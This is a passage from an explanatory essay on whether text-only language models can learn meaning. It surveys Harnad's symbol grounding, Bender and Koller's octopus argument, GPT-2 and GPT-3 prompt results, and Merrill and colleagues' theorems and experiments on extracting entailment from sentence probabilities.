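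Harnad illustrated the problem with a learner whose only source of information is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese characters, and looking those up leads to still more. He thought the task would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts from little besides the scripts themselves, though they could draw on a first language and their knowledge of the world. He believed that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position as someone trying to do so.

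The usual answer at the time was that the symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this ignored nearly all of the difficulty, because finding the horses in a scene is a large part of what a mind does. On this view, it makes no sense to build the symbol system first and attach a camera afterwards.

In Harnad's remedy, a system first needs what he called iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensory surfaces, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina. With these it can judge how alike two horses look. To recognise something as a horse, it also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features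 from examples and corrections. The word "horse" can then name whatever has the features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and could pick out a zebra the first time it saw one.

On this account, a learner can ground most words without direct contact with the objects they refer to. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", much as the listener in Durt's example learns "shehnai" from "Indian" and "oboe". Harnad did not say how many words a learner has to ground directly before it can learn the rest from other words, and that number later became important in the debate about language models.

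Harnad's system also differs from Searle's robot, in which the camera's signals arrive as additional arbitrary symbols. How Harnad's system handles the word "horse" depends partly on the sensory patterns connected to it, so a man who only matched shapes on paper would not be doing everything the system does. Harnad proposed testing whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, but he allowed that passing this behavioural test would not guarantee subjective meaning.

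Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because they lack explicit rules for combining symbols. A text-only transformer still faces the symbol grounding problem, because the networks in his proposal got their grounding from sensory input and a text-only model receives only token IDs. It can describe a zebra at length, but it has no visual input in which to identify one.

### Meaning as a link between expressions and intents

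In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) asked what a system could learn from training data that contained only form. They defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so their argument applies whether a model reads tokens, letters or bytes.

They defined meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window in a room the speaker and listener share. Other intents concern abstract things, such as bank accounts, or situations the speaker has made up.

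A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it. A speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits her intent. The listener infers her intent by combining the conventional meaning with what he knows about her and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

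Their central argument has these steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Data from only one side of a relation does not give a learner enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller supported their argument with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned the sound distinctions of Mandarin from a few sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio recordings. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from an adult who was attending to it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen.

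These studies are about how children learn, which may not be the only way to learn. They also fit the argument imperfectly, because television shows moving pictures along with speech. The Dutch children could see what people were talking about but had no interaction. If the finding carried over to machines, training a model on video would not be enough either.

### The octopus on the cable

In Bender and Koller's story, two fluent English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs and an underwater cable, which A and B use to exchange messages. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English at first, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can accurately predict how B will reply to A. He also notices that some words occur in similar contexts and might be interchangeable. He has never seen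 what the words refer to and couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

One day O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B. Bender and Koller think he may well fool A while the talk is about daily life, because such messages are mainly social and the replies only need to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went and what could be better. O cannot build one, since he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He notices that her message resembles earlier ones about nails and mangos. B often replied to those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be pleased with the answer, but Bender and Koller say this is because she alone gives it a meaning.

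Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. To help her, O would have to connect words accurately with real things and reason about those things in a situation he has never come across. Bender and Koller say the deception would fail at this point.

### Java programs without their outputs

People can disagree about what meaning is in a language such as English, so Bender and Koller added a stricter case using the programming language Java. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. In their example, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but never sees a program run. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output. In a companion example, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and has to say how many dogs in a picture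 are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, and say that this is their point. A system that knew what Java code means could run it, but the training data leaves out what the model would need to learn how.

But real Java code does include some outputs in its unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the right result. A test might check that add(3, 5) equals 8. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests. They add that the developer would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests, and that this would already give it partial grounding.

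Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, replied that no special equipment is necessary. If the text so far is "assertEquals(add(3, 5),", the next token is very probably 8, and a model can lower its loss by working out what the function returns. Code also contains less direct clues. Programmers almost always look up items in a list using numbers within the list's length, which reveals something about the values their calculations produce. Michael also noted that programmers choose which cases to test, so a model may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java. A later section covers a formal study of how much such assertions can reveal.

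Java is a poor example of data from only one side of a relation. A program's output is often a string of characters, so a text can contain both the program and its output. A text can't contain an actual coconut, so the claim that training data contains only expressions is much easier to defend for "coconut" than for "add".

### How the octopus differs from the room

Searle assumes that the machine answers perfectly and denies that it understands its answers, whereas Bender and Koller deny that a system trained only on form would keep giving good answers. Searle's argument also doesn't depend on where the program came from, so it applies even if the programmer speaks excellent Chinese. Bender and Koller are concerned with how a system gets its abilities, and with whether the data it learns from contains enough to produce them.

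The two arguments therefore differ on whether changing the training could help. Bender and Koller agree that a model trained on photographs with captions, or on conversations with a record of whether each one succeeded, could conceivably learn some meaning. They also exempt models that receive further training on reading-comprehension questions, because the examples specify relations between texts that go beyond form. None of these changes would satisfy Searle, because the retrained model would still be just a program.

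Bender and Koller claim that no amount of form can, in principle, teach meaning, and they predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Michael points out that they derive the prediction from the claim. During the online conference at which they presented the paper, Bender wrote that the point was to show what is missing from O's input, not really to ask whether O could fool A. A model that gives A good advice about the bear would therefore not refute the claim about what form can teach in principle.

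The prediction is also hard to refute, because it requires only that some test exists that the system would fail. However many tests a model passes, it could still fail another. Bender and Koller's position on translation is similarly hard to refute. Researchers had begun building translation models from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such models became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

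### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 did with the bear

Bender and Koller ran a small test of their prediction on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it a plea for help from someone who faced a bear and had some sticks. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. One was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to strap the sticks to one's chest and run away. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die.

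They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was also beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. In July 2020, the month of the conference, Michael reported that the blogger Gwern Branwen had tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, and that it got the arithmetic right. The two models had the same kind of training, so only more text and a bigger network can explain the difference. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites later work in which even small transformers learned to add whole numbers. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked how much a learner's preference for some patterns over others could help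 it build a correct model of what the data describes.

After Branwen reworked the prompt, GPT-3 also produced reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was less impressed by this, both because the prompt had needed reworking and because the training text very probably included national park advice on bears, whereas the octopus was supposed to face something new. The sums are better evidence, since the answer eight is correct however the reader interprets it.

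GPT-2's failures were weak evidence too. GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, and a web page that begins with a man shouting about a bear is likely to continue as a joke. Michael gives another example from BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. For "A robin is not a ___", its two most probable words were "robin" and "bird". This may show that BERT had no grasp of "not", but it may also reflect the difference between predicting what people write and saying what is true. A model could contain the relevant information and still not use it when someone asks a question.

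Today's chatbots routinely do sums and give emergency advice, but they are not clean tests of Bender and Koller's argument, because post-training takes them outside the class of systems it covers. Bender has nevertheless kept to her conclusion, arguing in a public debate described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* that large language models do not really understand. Her position is consistent with the 2020 paper, which made a claim in principle that did not depend on models giving bad answers.

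### Whether the definition decides the matter

Bender and Koller require meaning to connect language with something outside language. Anyone who equates meaning with inferential role will reject this requirement, because inferential role consists mostly of relations between expressions. Bender and Koller reply that they made their definition as general as they could, and that a definition without communicative intent ignores a core function of language.

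Even someone who accepts the definition can doubt the argument, because something absent from the data may still be learnable from it. Researchers regularly estimate hidden variables. Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which every observation depends on a state that nobody observes. An algorithm can sometimes work out from the observations alone how many states there are, how they follow one another and what each tends to produce, although it has to assume that the data has this form. The letters in "strawberry" were hidden in a similar sense, and models learned many of them from the order of token IDs.

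An algorithm can't recover in this way which state corresponds to which thing in the world. Michael explores this gap with another octopus story, in which O has worked out where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of the words refer to. O follows the cable ashore, and A shows him what the ends of each scale look like. O can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

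Bender accepted something close to this in the conference chat. She wrote that text has a great deal of structure, so a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle get a long way by combining the two. This extends Harnad's zebra example to a very large vocabulary supported by a few directly grounded words. Bender and Koller's paper describes what a model gets from text as a useful "reflection" of meaning, while Michael would call it a part of meaning. They agree that O lacks something before he comes ashore, and the practical question is how much he still has to learn there.

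### How much the octopus could have heard

The small size of O's sample may be why some readers find it obvious that he would fail. He has only seen two people on small islands exchange notes about their days, and they may never have mentioned a bear before the attack. The text used to train a language model, by contrast, includes hunting manuals, accident reports, physics exercises and instructions for lashing poles together.

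Bender and Koller say that the number of messages the octopus hears is irrelevant, since he may listen for as long as he likes. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, so without learning meaning he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses to keep replying sensibly. This is a good objection to memorising, but their octopus already does more than memorise, because he notices that "coconut" behaves like "mango" and uses the similarity in his reply. An octopus who had worked out from many descriptions that sticks are stiff, rope holds things together and bears avoid sharp points could combine these facts in a message that nobody had sent before.

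Guerzhoy compares O to an astronomer. For centuries astronomers predicted the movements of bodies they could not touch and whose workings they did not understand. Some of their theories were wrong and needed many small corrections, called epicycles, to fit the observations. A preference for simpler theories can help choose between such accounts, and Guerzhoy suggests that O could likewise look for the simplest account of life above the water that explains the messages.

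The comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers could at least see the planets and decide where to look next, while O has only messages and, as Guerzhoy notes, no influence over them until he cuts the cable. Michael raises a related worry about cause and effect. If O hears that people who carry sticks often get away from bears, he can't tell whether the sticks helped or whether experienced walkers carry them. People usually find out by changing something and watching what happens. O can't do this, but other people can, and a reader can learn from their written results without repeating the work. A large collection of text contains experiments, repair guides, recipes that went wrong and solved problems with every step shown.

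### Stochastic parrots and readers who supply the meaning

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of it concerns problems with very large language models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. It became famous for describing such a model as a stochastic parrot, a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means randomly determined.

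The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines a description with a conclusion. Language models do usually choose their words by a random draw from learned probabilities. The octopus story was supposed to establish the conclusion, that they do so without any reference to meaning, and the phrase adds no new argument for it. The comparison to a parrot also implies less ability than the octopus story does, because a parrot repeats what it has heard, whereas Bender and Koller thought that O could produce new sentences of the kind B used to write.

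The name does fit their explanation of why models seem to understand. People who read a sentence in a language they know can hardly avoid finding meaning in it. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple conversation program, became attached to it even when they knew what it was. Bender and Koller apply this to the catapult example. A assumes that the message comes from someone with something to say, so she works out what that person might have meant. On this view, however fluent an answer is, it is evidence of the reader's ability to find meaning, not of the model's understanding.

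If a sceptic can say this about any answer, no behaviour could count as evidence against the sceptic's view. Michael recalls a 2015 discussion of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that was supposed to require common sense. When asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed, Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, said it would mean the challenge was not the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90%, and researchers confirmed her view by finding unintended clues that made the questions easier. Michael warns that someone who gives her answer every time, without looking for such clues, has stopped paying attention to evidence.

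How much meaning a reader can supply depends on the message. "Cool idea, great job!" would suit almost anything A might have built, so nearly all of its meaning comes from her interpretation. Suppose instead that O tells her to lash the knife from her belt to the longer stick, brace the other end against a rock and keep the point towards the bear, and that this saves her life. She still connects the word "stick" to the sticks in her hands. But she could have interpreted bad advice just as easily, and it would not have stopped the bear, so her skill as a reader can't explain why O's advice was good. The explanation depends on what O had learned from the cable.

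## Whether sentence probabilities reveal what follows from what

Michael's point about unit tests leaves open how much a model could learn from assertions such as "add(3, 5) equals 8", even if it saw every one that anybody might write. The computer scientist William Merrill and several co-authors proved a limit on what a model can learn from such assertions. They then derived a way to tell from the probabilities of sentences whether one follows from another, and later tested it on real language models.

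### Learning from questions about equality

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives its learner better information than any real training text supplies. Programmers usually expect their assertions to pass, so code contains many true statements that two expressions are equal, but only the ones that programmers wrote. The learner in the paper can instead ask about any two expressions, using an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly. In an assertion query, the learner submits two expressions and a context, which is the text to their left and right, and the oracle answers whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

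Merrill and colleagues call their standard for success emulation. One program, the emulator, can consult the oracle and turns each expression into an internal representation. A separate judging program, which cannot consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The same pair of programs must work without error for every language in a given class, because the emulator is given no advance information about which language it is processing.

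Whether they can do so depends on how much an expression's value varies with context. In plain arithmetic, 2+6 equals 8 wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if all its expressions behave like this, and they prove that one emulator works for all such languages.

Their emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as the given expression. It stops at the first match and stores that string's position in the list. Given 2+6, it tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches 8. Given 5+3, it also stops at 8, so the two expressions get the same number. The search always ends because the list includes the original expression, which equals itself. Since an expression's value never changes with context, two expressions with the same number have the same value in every context.

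The procedure is too slow to be practical, and no language model works this way, but the proof only requires that it finish. A variant stores a table of answers instead of one number and can recover other relations, such as entailment, if the oracle answers questions about them. The table grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

### Programs that no finite number of queries can settle

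Variables break transparency. After x = 2 the expression x+6 has the value 8, and after x = 3 it has the value 9. To find out how much harm this can do, Merrill and colleagues built a class of languages from small Python programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

M is a hidden constant that is fixed within a language but differs between languages, and it can be any whole number or infinity. Other programs have other numbers in place of the 5. The learner has to work out when leq() has the same value as True, which is whenever the number in the program is less than M.

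A query about the program above reveals whether M is greater than 5. If M is infinite, the answer is yes whatever number the program contains. The emulator has to stop making queries at some point, say after trying numbers up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, so it stores the same representations in both languages. But if the program contains 1,001 instead of 5, leq() is true when M is infinite and false when M is 1,001, because 1,001 is not less than itself. The judging program has the same representations and the same context in both cases, so it must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. An emulator that made more queries would fail in the same way at a larger number.

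Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who knows M can easily evaluate these programs. They think the theorem supports Bender and Koller's doubt that a model can learn what code does just from the assertions in it.

The proof needs extreme conditions, however. It must allow M to be infinite, because otherwise the emulator could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer was no, and it would then know M exactly. It also requires correct answers about arbitrarily large numbers. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the emulator can halve the remaining range with each question. Twenty questions are enough for a limit of a million.

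Showing the learner some of the programs running wouldn't help either. A run of the program above prints the same True or False that the query had already revealed, so any finite number of demonstrations would leave the same two possibilities open. Finitely many examples can't determine a rule that covers infinitely many cases, even for learners that can see and touch things.

Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder than Python, if anything. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "That cat is asleep" depends on whether the cat in question is asleep. Their standard also allows no mistakes, but people often make mistakes in their own language and are still considered to understand it.

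An appendix to the paper considers a difficulty closer to real training text, which comes from many authors with different beliefs. Suppose the oracle answers yes if at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. In one situation, Ann and Ben think both sentences are false. In another, Ann still thinks so, but Ben believes one and rejects the other. Because of Ann, the oracle answers yes in both situations, so they could not be told apart even with infinitely many queries. A yes-or-no answer leaves out how many people hold each view, but the frequencies in a large body of text preserve some of that information.

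Experiments on context have given milder results than the theorem. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained language models on artificial languages. The models learned to reproduce the relations of meaning between expressions when every expression had the same value in all contexts, but did worse when the researchers made values depend on context and changed nothing else. The researchers also tested language models of the time on referential opacity, a feature of natural language where exchanging two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. For example, someone may believe that Mark Twain wrote novels without believing that Samuel Clemens did, though they were the same man. The models did not represent such differences well.

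### Speakers who pick true sentences at random

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) studied entailment and reached a more hopeful result by using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible world (every way things could be) in which x is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

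They began with a simple account of where text comes from. Each speaker believes that the world is a certain way and picks a sentence at random, with equal chances, from all those that would be true if that belief were right. The speaker keeps picking in the same way until the pick is an end marker, which is always available. Speakers may be wrong about the world, but they say only what they believe. The language model learns only how probable each text is across all speakers, not what any speaker believes.

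Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(xx) the probability that it begins with x said twice. The theorem is that

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

If x entails y, a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. The proof compares what each world contributes to these two probabilities. In a world where n sentences are true, counting the end marker, a speaker says each true sentence with probability 1/n and never says a false one.

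1. If x is true in a world, that world contributes its own probability times 1/n² to p(xx). If x is false there, it contributes nothing.
2. The world contributes the same amount to p(xy), but only if x and y are both true there.
3. Subtracting p(xy) from p(xx) therefore leaves the contributions of the worlds where x is true and y is false.
4. Each of these contributions is greater than zero, because every world has some probability. The difference is zero only if there are no such worlds, and in that case x entails y.

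A language with two sentences and an end marker is enough to show this. Suppose John has one cat in one world and two cats in another, and the worlds are equally likely. "John has a cat" is true in both worlds, and "John has two cats" is true only in the second. A speaker in the one-cat world can choose "John has a cat" or the end marker, and picks each with probability 1/2. A speaker in the two-cat world can choose either sentence or the end marker, and picks each with probability 1/3.

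| How the text begins | From the one-cat world | From the two-cat world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two cats", then "a cat" | 0 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18 | 1/18 |
| "two cats", then "two cats" | 0 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| "a cat", then "two cats" | 0 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| "a cat", then "a cat" | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1/18 | 13/72 |

The first two rows have the same total, 1/18, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The last two rows have different totals, 1/18 and 13/72, so "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats". The difference of 9/72, or 1/8, comes from the one-cat world, the only world where John has a cat but not two.

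A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would contain the information that anyone with two cats has a cat, even though it was trained only on sentences.

### Speakers who avoid redundancy

People do not choose true sentences at random. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is more likely to add "One is orange" than "I have a cat". The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow certain principles of cooperation, among them to say what they believe, to be informative and to be brief. The 2022 paper turns this into a formula. In a given world, the probability of a text is proportional to

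exp(α × information − cost)

Here exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets. The information is how much the text helps a listener identify the speaker's world, the cost might be the text's length, and α sets how heavily information counts. A sentence that follows from what the speaker has said gives the listener no information.

Random truthful speakers are as likely to say something redundant as anything else, but Gricean speakers are not, so the test has to change. With $ for the end marker, it becomes

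p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares how likely a speaker is to add y after saying x with how likely they are to stop. If x entails y, neither choice tells the listener anything new, so the probabilities differ only because saying y takes more effort than stopping. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after the speaker has said y. Repeating y adds no information either, so this ratio also depends only on the effort of saying y. If saying y takes 3 more units of effort than stopping, both ratios are *e*⁻³, or about 0.05.

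Merrill and colleagues first published this as an exact test, like the one for random speakers, but later issued an erratum. The two ratios are equal whenever x entails y, but they can also be equal when the sentences nearly contradict each other. For example, "I'm not in North America" and "I'm in a US state" are both true only in Hawaii. With random speakers, a world where y is false lowers p(xy), and nothing can offset the loss. But a Gricean speaker in Hawaii has a strong reason to add the second sentence, because it tells the listener so much. The extra probability from worlds like that can offset the losses from the others.

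The same paper contains a more general result that does not depend on Grice. The probabilities of texts determine a relation of meaning, such as entailment, if whenever two interpretations of the language disagree about that relation, speakers would be more likely to produce at least one text under one interpretation than the other. This condition is weak, since what sentences mean affects what people say. But the proof gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

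### How much text the test needs

These theorems assume a model that has every probability right. A less perfect learner could estimate each sentence's probability by counting how often it occurs, but its errors would have to be small relative to the true probabilities. An error of one in a billion hardly matters for a common sentence but ruins the estimate for a sentence whose probability is itself one in a billion, and most sentences are rare, especially long ones.

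Merrill and colleagues assumed about twenty plausible choices for each next word, so each extra word in a sentence multiplies the text needed by 21. They estimated that about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data, would be enough to test entailment between four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many.

Both numbers are rough. The derivation doubles the cost because the test involves two sentences in a row, but later omits the doubling. With it, the numbers would be about 10¹⁶ and 10³². However, the formula gives an amount of text guaranteed to be enough for a given accuracy, and less might suffice. Even the lower figures rule out learning entailment between sentences of ordinary length by counting.

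A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence that nobody has written before, because it has learned how the parts combine rather than counting whole sentences. Merrill and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the models of 2022 would pass their test. The test includes p(yy), the probability of saying sentence y twice in a row, which Gricean speakers hardly ever do. A model could get this probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its training loss, so training does little to correct the error.

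The method had some success in a toy language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, one for each combination of worlds in which an utterance could be true. Merrill and colleagues simulated Gricean speakers to generate up to ten million texts, then compared simple counts with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it, on about 1.1 million pairs. Given the same amount of text, the trigram model separated entailed pairs from the rest more clearly than simple counts did, and it handled longer sentences better.

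### The reversed test in real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to ordinary English. They took the logarithm of each side of the equation and subtracted one from the other:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theory, the score should be near zero if x entails y and higher if it does not. The researchers only read off the probabilities the models gave to pairs of sentences, and did not ask the models whether one sentence followed from another.

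The main data came from four collections of sentence pairs built by crowd workers, called RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, which ranged in size from 2,490 to 392,702 pairs. The researchers also generated smaller sets from templates to test particular constructions. They used the smallest and largest models in six families, from a GPT-2 with 117 million weights to a Llama 2 with 70 billion.

They measured success with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. Guessing gives 50%. On all four collections, the scores separated the two kinds of pair better than guessing and better than a baseline that used only sentence lengths, though far from perfectly. But entailed pairs had the higher scores, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A sentence that followed from x was relatively likely to come after x, although a Gricean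 speaker would have avoided it as redundant.

The reversed sign was consistent across collections and models, so it is unlikely that the researchers simply picked a direction that fitted by chance. Merrill and colleagues also trained a small statistical model to predict entailment from the four log probabilities alone, with no constraints on their weights. It gave the first two terms roughly equal weights with the reversed signs. Its weights for the other two were smaller and less regular, perhaps because transformers tend to copy earlier text and so overestimate p(yy). The overall pattern remained after they removed contradictory pairs from the collections.

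Models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed test. This comparison used bits per byte, which Schaeffer and Koyejo found is not neutral between tokenisers. A cleaner comparison uses versions of a single model, Pythia 12B, saved at different stages of pretraining. Its results improved with training, rising sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens. Only the amount of training differed between versions, so learning to predict text evidently made the model's probabilities more sensitive to entailment.

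The template sets gave a more mixed picture:

| Premise | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
| Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |
| I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |
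| At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |

### Why people say what already follows

The assumption that speakers avoid redundancy seemed the most likely to be wrong. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and a question-and-answer site. They used two automatic classifiers to check whether the sixth sentence followed from the first five, then removed mistakes by hand. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. By the researchers' conservative estimate, Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000.

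About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated something for effect. One reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, a Wikipedia passage about a fossil reptile rules out all but one of the groups the animal might have belonged to, then names the remaining group, which anyone following the argument could already have inferred.

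The researchers tried to extend the theory to cover both habits. People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If this explained the reversal, a version of the test that repeats x several times before y should work in the original direction, because the listener would be unlikely to have missed x. With five repetitions, the test still worked in the reversed direction, and it worked better than before. Most of the improvement also appeared when the researchers inserted blank spaces instead of repetitions, so it probably came from the extra computation a model does on a longer text.

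Explanations are a more promising candidate. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so a speaker who has just given one may find the conclusion worth stating. The researchers added this to the theory by letting y take less effort after a helpful x. If the reduction in effort is large enough, it outweighs the lack of new information, and the score is higher for entailed pairs, as they had observed. They tested one consequence by adding irrelevant sentences to the premise. "Olivia lives in Paris" makes "Olivia lives in France" easier to take in, but it should help less when followed by facts about where other people live. In the largest models, the score did fall as they added more of these facts, but smaller models gave inconsistent results. The account might also explain the pairs with "or", since "I saw James" does not prepare a listener for a mention of Olivia.

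None of this establishes that human redundancy caused the reversal. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the models could instead be systematically misjudging probabilities, in which case the reversal would be evidence about transformers more than about how people write.

### Entailment or mere relatedness

A model might also score above chance without detecting entailment, merely by favouring related continuations, because an entailed sentence usually has the same subject as its premise and many of the same words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones, partly because of this bias towards related words. It describes earlier experiments with a story about visiting an exhibition at an art museum. Both "painting" and "toothbrush" were impossible as the next word, yet language models gave "painting"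 the higher probability. People's expectations as they read show the same bias.

Models use similar shortcuts when asked directly whether one sentence follows from another. *Sources of LLM Hallucination in Natural Language Inference* (2023) tested three large models and found them 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to say wrongly that one sentence followed from the other when the premise used rarer words than the conclusion. The shortcut often works, because specific words such as "spaniel" are usually rarer than general ones such as "dog". The models did much worse on pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

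Relatedness cannot easily explain the results with "some" and "none", since those sentences differ by a single word. But "None of the crops failed" contradicts its premise, so a model could get these pairs right only by detecting contradictions. The 2024 results suggest that the models' probabilities contained partial information about entailment, mixed with cruder associations that the test does not separate out. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models. The largest models Merrill and colleagues used date from 2023, and since their better models scored higher, the scores are a poor guide to what current models have learned.

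### Entailment without reference

These results are encouraging for anyone who thinks that meaning is inferential role. Entailment is a large part of inferential role, and the theorems show how co-text can reveal it without labelled inferences. Merrill and colleagues conclude that an ideal language model encodes the meaning of sentences "in this inferentialist sense". Durt's premise that training supplies only co-text is still true, but a learner can get more from co-text than which words tend to occur together.

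This will not satisfy someone who thinks that meaning is reference. Merrill and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that if understanding an expression means identifying the object or situation in the world that it is about, then a system without grounding cannot understand it in any direct sense. For example, their emulator gives 2+6 and 5+3 the same number, but that number is only a position in a list of strings and does not refer to the quantity eight.

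The same is true of the cat sentences. The only facts about John and his cats that the calculation used were how likely each world was and which sentences were true in it. If "John has a cat" had meant that Mary owns a boat, and "John has two cats" that she owns two, speakers in a one-boat world and a two-boat world would have produced the same texts with the same probabilities, including the 13/72.

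## Whether a pattern of numbers can be matched to the world without a key

In its strongest form, the number-sequence argument applies even to a model that has learned every regularity in its sequences. Those regularities would be the same if the numbers stood for something else, as they were with John's cats and Mary's boats. The token IDs provably carry no information, but it is disputed whether the remaining pattern is rich enough for someone without a key to match it to the world.

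### Swapping every token ID

Suppose we relabel a trained model's training text with a rule that swaps token IDs one for one, giving token i the new ID π(i). To make the model match, we move row i of its embedding table to row π(i). We do the same with its output table, where row i holds the numbers that the model multiplies by its final vector to get token i's score. Everything between the two tables stays the same.

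1. Where the old model looked up row i, the new one looks up row π(i), which now holds the same numbers. The same vectors therefore enter the first layer.
2. The layers never receive the IDs, so they produce the same final vector.
3. The new model scores token π(j) with the row that the old model used for token j, so the score is the same.
4. The sum in softmax has the same terms in a different order, so token π(j) gets the probability that token j had.
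5. If token j came next in the old text, π(j) comes next in the new one. The loss is the same at every position.

The weight changes calculated in training also match, row for row, so two models that start from matching values and train on the two versions of the text remain copies of each other, apart from rounding. Developers draw the starting values at random and in the same way for every row, so no numbering has an advantage.

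Relabelling tokens preserves only their order and where they repeat. "The cat saw the cat" becomes a first token, a second, a third, then the first and second again.

### One pattern, many sets of things

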